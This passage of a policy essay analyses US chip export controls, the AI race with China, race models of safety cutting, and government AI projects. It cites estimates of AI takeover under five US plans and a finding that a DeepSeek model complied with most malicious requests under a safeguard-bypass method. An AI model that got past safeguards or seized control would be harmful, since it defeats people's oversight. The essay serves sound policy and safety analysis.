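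On November 16 the administration released the rule on rented computing that Congress had been discussing for years. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), although the Commerce Department normally leads on such rules. Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere outside the US will give a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100s. Chips already installed can fall under the rule if the data centre later takes on such a customer (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also require licences, with exceptions for some American companies. The same document finally repealed the diffusion rule.

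Chinese developers might get around the threshold by splitting their work. Tang and Tran's working group had warned in February that if a customer could spread a job over ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower. A lower threshold would mean monitoring many more ordinary customers. The November rule helps by counting linked data centres together, but unrelated providers may not know that they share a customer.

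### Did the new controls slow Chinese developers?

The first evidence came within days, in a Reuters report published by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot, a Beijing developer that trains its models on rented chips, mostly overseas, has been releasing a major model about every six months. A person familiar with its operations said it expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

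These are forecasts from anonymous sources, and the companies may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage. Z.ai was already behind schedule before the rule took effect. One source blamed part of that delay on American companies' growing success in blocking distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Much of the rule's effect is still to come, because existing operators have until February 17, 2027, to get licences (Lin, 2026, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*).

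The companies are already adapting. Moonshot has looked for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design, which it says matches models about three or four times its size. Chen Jing, a Chinese analyst quoted in the state-run Global Times article *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, thinks existing Nvidia chips can keep current services going for six to 12 months. Training the next generation of models will be harder.

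### Turning chips into time

A compute advantage is easier to judge as a lead in time. Suppose that the computing power available to American developers grows by a factor *g* every year and that they now have *R* times as much as their Chinese rivals. They had China's present amount *t* years ago, where *g* multiplied by itself *t* times equals *R*. Taking logarithms gives:

lead in years = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

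Developers have increased the computing power they use to train leading models roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage in computing power amounts to a lead of about 1.7 years (ln 10 / ln 4 = 2.30 / 1.39).

The size of the advantage depends on what one counts. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 15% and the US share at 75%, five times as much, with the other 10% in the rest of the world. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives China a similar share, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented ones, out of some 20 million worldwide. Two other estimates compare only what each country's companies produce in a year, so they show how far behind China might fall if it had to rely on its own chips.

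| What the estimate compares | US advantage | Lead at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| All computing power today (AI Futures Project) | 5 times | 1.2 years |
| All computing power under tighter controls (a study cited by Anthropic) | 11 times | 1.7 years |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | More than 25 times | More than 2.3 years |
| US and Huawei output in 2026 (IFP, cited by Feith) | 43 to 111 times | 2.7 to 3.4 years |

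The lead also depends on how fast computing power grows. A fivefold advantage is a lead of 1.5 years if computing power triples every year and one year if it grows fivefold.

Because the formula uses logarithms, closing any one leak lengthens the American lead by less than the size of the leak suggests. If China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents and 660,000 of them were smuggled, removing the smuggled chips would lengthen the lead by a little over two months. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so delivering all 879,000 approved H200s at once would shorten the lead by about as much. Increasing the American advantage from fivefold to elevenfold would lengthen the lead by almost seven months.

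The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the export controls as a whole make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If those companies spent the same amount with or without the controls, the higher price would put them about four months behind. They also spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025, which accounts for another year of delay. By these estimates, the spending gap sets Chinese companies back more than the controls do, although they might spend more if they could buy the best chips freely.

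The actual gap between the models is smaller than 1.2 years. Anthropic put it at "at least several months" in May. One reason is distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities to industry (NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*). In one project, researchers in Shanghai chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still requires chips. But if it lets a Chinese developer reach the same level with half the computing power, it cuts the lead from 14 months to eight, assuming fourfold annual growth.

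In September 2026 US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web reported that three security agencies had named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Anthropic said the same month that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. Distillation isn't generally illegal. When American officials raised it in July, Chinese officials called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. American companies can at least block suspicious accounts, and the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot suggest that this works. But according to Reuters' source, blocking has also led Moonshot to distill models from Google and Meta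 instead, so one company's defences have limited effect.

Stealing model weights would shorten the lead much more abruptly. A thief who copied the best American model would match it at once, and would then need chips only to run it and to train its successor. Algorithms are harder to fit into the formula, which assumes that both sides use their chips equally well. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods. These methods lengthen its lead only until a rival reads about them, hires someone who knows them or works them out independently.

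### The case for tighter controls

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tighter controls through two scenarios. In the first, the US stops chip smuggling and Chinese access to chips overseas, tightens controls on chipmaking equipment and blocks distillation. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the second, the US leaves these gaps open or sells China more chips. Chinese models stay a few months behind, and China makes up for this by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and selling it cheaply abroad.

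Anthropic is most afraid that the Chinese government would use advanced AI for surveillance, repression and hacking. It points out that if a Chinese company had built Mythos first, the Chinese government would have been first to have a tool for finding flaws in everyone else's software. Anthropic also argues that companies only a few months apart have less time to test their models for safety. It cites CAISI's finding that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

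If distillation continues, the seven months from the table fall well short of the one-to-two-year lead in Anthropic's first scenario, so that scenario also depends on stopping distillation. The scenarios leave out two important possibilities: the US might build a long lead and then use it to release dangerous models faster, or controls might work for three years but leave China with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict, so its reasoning needs careful checking, though the chip figures mostly come from others.

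Feith's case rests more on hardware. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei also struggles to make enough chips. According to the IFP estimates that Feith cites, it will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while the US produces 6.89 million. Chinese executives complain about the shortage, which is evidence that the controls work.

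For Feith, chipmaking equipment may be the most important part of the restrictions. A chip sold to China adds computing power now, but a chipmaking machine adds more every year. Since 2019 the Netherlands, at American urging, has kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China, but Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China many other tools. Feith asked Congress for a set of bills to limit chip sales, align allies' equipment controls, cover rented computing and require chip companies to build in protection against smuggling. The House had passed the bill on rented computing by 369 votes to 22 in January, but the Senate had not taken it up by May. Acting in January would have given the government about ten more months of the restrictions it eventually imposed in November.

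### The case for looser controls

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 26, 2026) defends the H200 sales. It argues that scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with only modest gains on tests and no dramatic breakthroughs. If leading models are becoming interchangeable, it argues, export controls achieve little and cost American companies the most valuable part of the world's largest chip market. It accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were close and required the best chips, because a delay of a few years could have given the US a permanent advantage.

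The premise was weak even in February, because scores on hard tests of mathematics and hacking had risen steeply during 2025. Within about two months of the article, Anthropic had given its first outside users access to Mythos, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. By September, models could solve nearly all the problems in the FrontierMath test. Progress clearly had not stopped, though none of this proves that superintelligence is imminent. By the article's reasoning, continued progress strengthens the case for controls.

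Brookings also points out that Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, had built GLM-5 entirely on Chinese chips, with coding abilities similar to those of American models. That is still a good reason not to expect controls to stop China altogether. It is weaker evidence that controls can't delay China, since the same company may now have to postpone GLM-5.5 because it cannot rent enough American chips.

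Jensen Huang's argument for selling does not depend on a plateau. He argues that Chinese developers will depend on the US if they build everything on Nvidia's chips and software, whereas a ban guarantees customers for Huawei. Some evidence supports the second claim. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips (The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026)), and DeepSeek will reportedly use Huawei's chips for its next major model. In September, Huawei brought its next AI chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027.

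The first half looks much weaker, because China's government doesn't want its companies to depend on Nvidia and can prevent it. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing allowed some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, in a ratio it set. They expect H200s to help Chinese companies through a shortage while domestic production grows. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American controls to provoke it, and Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before 2022.

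Controls probably make Chinese companies more eager to buy domestic chips, but Huawei still has to be able to make them. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. So anyone who worries about Chinese self-sufficiency has a strong reason to restrict memory and chipmaking equipment, even if they would allow sales of some finished chips.

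A column in Hindustan Times makes a better case for leniency over rented computing. It argues that letting Chinese companies use chips in Southeast Asia was a reasonable trade-off, because it drew business away from Chinese chipmakers and may have let American intelligence monitor what went in and out. Renting also lets the US cut off access later, which it can't do with chips it has sold. Moonshot depends on overseas data centres, so the November rule may slow it more than if it had spent the past two years buying Huawei chips. But leniency works only if officials track who is renting and are ready to act. The Trump administration had dropped the reporting and licensing system through which they might have found out, and Chinese developers used the rented chips to train flagship models in the meantime.

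Moolenaar proposed a compromise in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. The government would allow chips only slightly better than the best that China could mass-produce, instead of fixing a limit in advance. Nvidia could then take customers from Huawei without letting China build much that it couldn't build already. Officials would need good intelligence about Chinese factories and would have to update the limit often, but the principle is sensible. Under it, the H20 and the more powerful H200 would both have remained banned.

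### Does a longer lead make a deal more likely?

Some of the AI Futures Project's staff are unsure whether controls help at all, because their preferred plan is an agreement with China to slow down. Marsh explains that controls make a race without a deal look worse for China, which gives it more reason to negotiate, but better for the US, which gives Washington less reason to.

Tighter chip controls can make a deal between the US and China more or less likely, depending on how each government rates a race. Suppose, using invented scores, that both rate a deal at 60 out of 100, and that tighter controls raise the US rating of a race by 15 points and lower China's by 15. If the US initially rates a race at 40 and China rates it at 65, China refuses a deal. Tighter controls change those ratings to 55 and 50, so both governments now prefer a deal. But if the US starts at 50 and China at 45, both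 already prefer a deal, and the same controls raise the US rating to 65, so the US refuses.

The White House's talk of dominance suggests that by 2026 American reluctance was a real obstacle to a deal, which is a reason not to assume that a longer lead would bring one. But a short lead is risky too, because if China is only a few months behind, an American government that wants to slow down can't safely do so for long without an agreement.

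Marsh thinks controls on finished chips would be useful if very powerful AI arrives soon and the US has to manage without a deal. If there is more time, Marsh sees two disadvantages to them. Smuggling leaves China with chips that inspectors would struggle to find later, and a larger Chinese chip industry makes future American controls less effective. Marsh is more hopeful about restricting chipmaking equipment while allowing sales of chips with location reporting or other built-in checks.

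Location checks are already possible, if imprecise. Nvidia has software that can show which country its newest chips are in, and Tang and Tran's working group put the precision of early systems at a few hundred miles. That is enough to show that a chip registered in Texas is in Shanghai, but not always which side of a border it is on. On November 30, 2026, after the scandal, Nvidia said it would require some overseas AI data centres to use a tracking tool. If Washington had required such a tool before approving the H200, it would have had some way of checking where the chips went.

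## Did treating AI as a race with China make things worse?

Most people who argue about chip controls agree that America should stay ahead of China but disagree about how. Treating AI as a race probably did make things worse, mainly because by 2024 the race had become a standard argument against American safety rules. But the rivalry is real, and American companies would have competed hard with each other even if nobody in Washington had mentioned China.

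### How the race idea reached the White House

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American companies soon began to cite it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of an AI race with China from that point. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would make the US fall behind Chinese competitors.

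Under Biden, the idea of an AI race with China gained a theoretical basis. After ChatGPT came out, senior officials adopted three beliefs from people who worried about AGI: it might arrive soon ("short timelines"), it might improve very suddenly ("fast takeoff"), and whoever had it first might gain lasting dominance (a "decisive strategic advantage"). Together, these beliefs imply that coming second is almost as bad as not competing. By January 2025, Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's top officials "came back to China".

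The Trump administration still treated AI as a race with China but changed what winning meant. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined winning as the world running on American chips and software instead of Chinese ones. A race for market share is a much weaker reason to skip safety testing, because falling behind at any one point doesn't mean losing everything. A company that tests for another three months loses some sales but can win them back.

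The administration nevertheless used the race to justify removing rules. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, and Sacks responded that the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. But since August 2023, before Biden issued the order, China had required developers of public chatbots to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities.

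Companies made the same argument in public. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests that included looser copyright rules for training data. Anthropic used the race to argue for chip controls and Nvidia used it to argue against them, so officials could learn very little from the argument itself.

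Transformer's account is one-sided, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported some of the think tanks that spread the Biden-era ideas. Self-interested lobbying also doesn't make the claim about a race false. The Biden administration believed in the race at least as firmly as its successor, yet still made frontier developers report their safety tests, so the belief alone did not prevent regulation. The damage came when officials assumed any domestic rule would help China without checking how much delay it would cause.

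### The case for going faster

The argument for speed starts with security. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would decide the balance of military power and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. He has since gained a financial interest in the argument by starting a hedge fund that invests in such businesses. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a related "entente strategy" in 2024, in which allied democracies would build AI quickly, deny rivals the best chips, and then offer them a share of the benefits if they became more democratic.

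A lead might also make AI safer. If the most careful developer is a year ahead, it can stop for six months when a test goes badly without losing its lead, which it couldn't do if it were only a week ahead. People who hold this view see no conflict between speed now and caution later, because they think moving fast now gives the developer time to be careful later.

The AI Action Plan warns that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, and it calls for faster permits for data centres and power plants. Safety-minded forecasters have less reason to oppose this proposal than the rest of the plan. If the biggest data centres are in Texas, American officials can inspect them or shut them down, whereas they have struggled even to find out who uses American chips in Malaysia. But more data centres would also speed up AI research unless the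 government limited what companies did with them.

Delaying superintelligence could also mean more deaths from causes it would have prevented. About 60 million people die every year, roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. If superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. The delay would then save lives on balance only if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If AI prevented only one death in ten, the threshold would be 0.07 points. Counting lost economic growth raises the threshold, and counting future generations lowers it a great deal.

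People who put the risk of extinction at 20% will think a well-used year of delay easily passes this test, while those who put it at 0.5% will think no delay could pass under the generous assumption, because there isn't enough risk to remove. The accelerationist argument is therefore strong for people who are confident that AI is safe, but for everyone else its strength depends on how people would use the extra year.

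Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, also doubt that anyone has much choice. They argue that technologies tend to appear once their ingredients exist, so the main effect of a country abstaining is that someone else builds them first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, which gives this argument some support. Several of the projects were run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

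But very few of those projects could afford the chips to build a frontier model today. Even if superintelligence is inevitable, it matters whether it arrives after one year of AI-driven research or after ten, so people who expect it can still prefer that it come slowly.

### Why rivals race when both would rather not

A simple game shows how two governments can both race even if each would prefer that neither did. The scores below are invented, and America's comes first in each pair.

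| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| America races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose each country scores the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If China holds back, America gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. America therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

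Now suppose that racing ahead alone is so dangerous that it is worth 2 to the winner instead of 4. If China holds back, America now does better by holding back too, since 3 is more than 2. The same is true for China, so neither country has a reason to abandon mutual restraint. But mutual racing is still stable, because a country that holds back alone gets only 1. America should hold back if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same. If the chance is exactly one half, holding back and racing are each worth an average of 2.

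Inspections can solve the problem in the second game, because each country only needs to know what the other is doing. In the first game, each country also needs a way to punish cheating.

Which game the two countries are in depends on how dangerous their leaders think AI is. Suppose winning is worth 5 if the AI works as intended and 0 if it causes a disaster. A president who puts the chance of disaster at 20% values a win at 4, and one who puts it at 60% values it at 2. With the other scores unchanged, restraint becomes stable once the estimated risk passes 40%. Officials who dismiss the danger will see a prisoner's dilemma, and they will expect China to cheat on any deal because they would do so themselves.

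In practice developers choose how careful to be, as well as whether to compete. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that choice. Each of *n* teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

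A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled anyone is, themselves included. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *ε* × *se*/*μ*. It also pays a price, because it wins one time in *n* and is then more likely to cause a disaster. That costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

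*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the answer is more than 1, they choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
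| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised that, in their model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. Teams that find out they are nearly level cut safety to get in front. When skill matters twice as much as cutting safety (*μ* = 2), two fully hostile teams face no risk of disaster if they know nothing, a 33% risk if they know only their own skill and a 42% risk if they also know each other's.

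The case against the government finding out how far ahead of China it was depends on the model's assumption that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, with a number *m* that sets how much a lead counts. With a lead of 0.5, a team wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and 99% of the time if *m* is 10. The paper finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive. Public knowledge of everyone's abilities adds to the risk, compared with private knowledge, only in very decisive races. In other races it lowers the risk, because rivals who learn that they are far apart stop competing so hard.

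Better intelligence about a rival is probably worth having, as long as the government doesn't believe that a lead of a few weeks would be decisive. The race to build the atomic bomb supports this view. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

Both results count against the way Washington talked about AI. The phrase "global dominance" gives China reason to think America would use a win against it, which raises *e*. The theory of a decisive strategic advantage encourages both governments to act as if *m* were very high. In these models, rivals who believe these claims cut safety further, even though the technology is the same.

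The models also give accelerationists some support. When everyone's skill is known, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. So a bigger lead increases safety, provided the rival can't close the gap and the leader behaves as the model predicts.

A rival that falls behind may take more risks, though. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They tended to copy their opponent's last choice, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. People playing a game have much less to lose than governments do. Still, the experiment suggests that pushing China further behind could make American developers more careful and Chinese developers less so.

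### Is China racing?

China clearly wants to be strong in AI, but it is much less clear that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Its main plan for using the technology, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The plan focuses on using AI across industry, partly to cope with an ageing population. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to electricity and the steam engine. The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's chips in one large project.

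China's behaviour mostly fits the view that it is not racing to build superintelligence. A government that thought superintelligence was two years away would probably let its companies buy every good chip they could get, but Beijing discouraged them from buying the H200 during an acute chip shortage. It also requires developers to pass a review before they release a public chatbot. These reviews deal mainly with political content, so they are weak evidence of how China would treat catastrophic risks, but they show that it will slow its own companies to keep control.

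Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. By the time it listed on the stock market, Zhipu (now Z.ai) had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists doubt that bigger chatbots will ever lead to AGI, and think AI must first learn to act in the physical world.

There is evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Low spending may reflect a lack of chips and money more than a lack of ambition. Turning down the H200 would also make sense if the Chinese government expects a long contest and wants to build its own chip industry first. Chinese developers have stayed only months behind US developers, partly through distillation, so China could be close to superintelligence without having made it a national goal. Public documents would not reveal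 a secret programme, although a large one would need many chips, which China is short of.

Intentions can also change quickly. Kokotajlo asked on the podcast of Lawfare, a legal and national security site, how China and Russia would react to an American company with self-improving superintelligences. They might expect America to use them to undermine their governments, and start racing or prepare an attack. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that even an obedient American superintelligence would lead to catastrophe for Americans. It asks readers to imagine that China was about to win instead, which can help them see why Beijing might not stay calm.

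It is hard to establish whether American talk has already pushed China towards racing. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line about dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one anecdote, and the 2022 chip controls probably mattered more to Beijing than any slogan, but a government loses nothing by leaving such a line out.

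Some people who want a deal with China still talk about a race. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, criticised drafts of the AI Futures Project's plan for focusing on the race with China, and he expects other kinds of disruption. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies that he has always hated the framing too, but that officials now think this way and would dismiss a plan that ignored it. He is probably right about the officials, but every plan written for them then risks reinforcing their belief that the US is in a race.

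### Five plans and their odds

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Plan A, describes five ways America could respond in 2029. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. The group sorts its plans mainly by how much they slow AI development. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) collects the estimates from the group's supplements, which split Plan C in two.

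| Plan | What America does | From automated coding to AI that could seize power | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and uses the extra time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
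| C | Leaves it to the leading company to slow down a little | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Seeks an indefinite worldwide halt | No estimate | No estimate | Under "other" |

Eli Lifland made the speed and takeover estimates, which assume that America attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column shows the range among five authors. Other summaries differ slightly. For example, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it" in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. The plan names can be confusing because Marsh used "burn the lead" for Plan B, and the group later used it for Plan C.

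All five of those authors think the most likely scenario is Plan D, in which companies spend at least 1% of their resources on safety and otherwise go as fast as they can. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo". Kokotajlo became a little more hopeful soon afterwards, when OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably to the employees who had asked the government to prepare for a slowdown.

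Lifland admits that the takeover figures are guesses. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D at 10%, while his co-author Ryan Greenblatt puts it at 55%. That 45-point difference is almost as large as the gap between Plan A and Plan D in Lifland's estimates. Greenblatt, who is chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, came second among 413 entrants in a contest to forecast AI in 2025. His result deserves some weight, but nobody has a track record of predicting AI takeovers.

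The estimates have also changed over time. Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of takeover at 7% under an earlier version of Plan A and at 75% under a Plan E with almost no safety effort. A year later, the authors' individual estimates for Plan A ran from 19% to 30%, so even the group's preferred plan is very dangerous by its own estimates.

The ranking is more believable than the numbers. Each step from D towards A gives people more time to find and fix problems, and someone who halved every estimate of risk would still put the plans in the same order. There are stronger objections to the ranking itself. If superintelligence is decades away, all this effort is wasted. If China cheated successfully, Plan A could turn into a race in which America had handicapped itself. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the whole scenario so implausible that he struggled to know where to start, because he doesn't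 believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful.

Plan B takes the race idea to its conclusion, and Marsh explains why it is hard to end well. America could build a decisive weapon and impose its will on China, or it could hand control to AI systems it did not yet trust. China could foresee either and start a war. Or the two countries could still make a deal, but by then there would be many more chips to track down and far less goodwill. Anyone who recommends racing to win should say which of these outcomes they intend.

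### Does anyone spend a lead on safety?

The best argument for racing is that a lead gives the leader time to be cautious, so it matters whether leaders have ever used that time that way. A few cases are encouraging. OpenAI had little competition when it finished training GPT-4 in 2022, and it spent about six months testing and adjusting the model before release. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected users for about two months before releasing a version with stronger safeguards to the public.

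In both cases, though, the company delayed a release, which does not slow research because the company can keep using the model internally and working on the next one. If the main danger is automated AI research, a company that delays a release in this way has not given up any of its lead.

*AI 2040* includes a fictional account of how a real pause might fail, with ordinary commercial pressure driving each step. Under Plan C, the leading American company stops just before it fully automates its research. Its competitors catch up and China closes in. The companies then tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still move faster than China, and the research resumes.

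The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The United States started it for fear that Germany would build a bomb, but by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else carried on, partly because the United States was still at war with Japan and probably also because they had almost finished.

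The Trump administration's record is mixed. Trump chose to protect America's lead rather than use it when he cancelled the signing of a voluntary testing order in May 2026. But the Fable shutdown a month later shows that officials still acted when they were frightened enough, though the race may have stopped them from preparing.

A single company also can't easily use the national lead to slow down. On the Lawfare podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo put America's lead over China at about six months. But the AI Futures Project thinks the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its nearest rivals in 2025. A company that paused for three months would have lost its place to another American company long before China caught up. Domestic competition therefore limits caution most, and the US government could have dealt with some of it without China's agreement.

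The government could, for example, have said in advance how it would use the country's lead over China. CAISI already tests Chinese models against American ones. Whenever CAISI judged the best Chinese model to be more than four months behind, the government could have required every American frontier developer to spend two months on safety tests before training a more capable system. Because all of them would have waited, none would have lost customers to the others, and the United States would still have been ahead afterwards. Congress would probably have had to pass a law, and the rule would have had to cover models that only a company's own staff use, since those speed up research.

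## Should the government have built its own advanced AI?

Merging the leading AI companies into one national project would have ended the competition between them and let the government decide how to use the country's lead over China. Washington was probably right not to try it. The government could have gotten most of the security benefits without a takeover, and a national project would have given one administration sole control of the technology and given China a reason to attack the project. But officials should have planned for a crisis in which they might want to take control.

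### What the project would pool

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a government effort in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that some kind of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. The companies might work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so their researchers would not have to become government employees. Allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join, and private companies would develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

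Aschenbrenner thought no start-up could protect its model weights from an all-out Chinese espionage campaign, and no chief executive should command what might become the world's most powerful weapon. He also thought competing companies would struggle to slow down together, whereas a single project could delay a training run for three months without losing ground to an American rival.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. Dean Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that the rest of the 800-page report seemed never to mention AGI or the Manhattan Project. He guessed that some of the people who wrote it had added the idea to test the public's reaction. A year later Trump signed an order on the Genesis Mission, a programme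 for using AI in scientific research. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, the order compared its own urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order left the frontier companies in private hands.

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how much a government project would speed up AI development. The Apollo programme cost about 0.8% of GDP a year at its peak, which would be $244 billion a year today. That much money could pay for a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the trend. Merging the companies' existing computing power would give the largest project four or five times as much as it would otherwise have, putting it about a year ahead of the trend.

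Money is a weak reason for a government project, because four technology companies together expected to invest more in AI in 2025 than an Apollo-sized programme would cost. The government could add legal power, security and a single chain of command. The extra year also helps safety only if the people in charge spend it on safety, but the commission wanted a programme "dedicated to racing".

### The 2025 forecasting workshop

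*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, gives the most careful estimate of whether a project would happen. They ran a three-hour online workshop for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts' past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA and two major AI companies.

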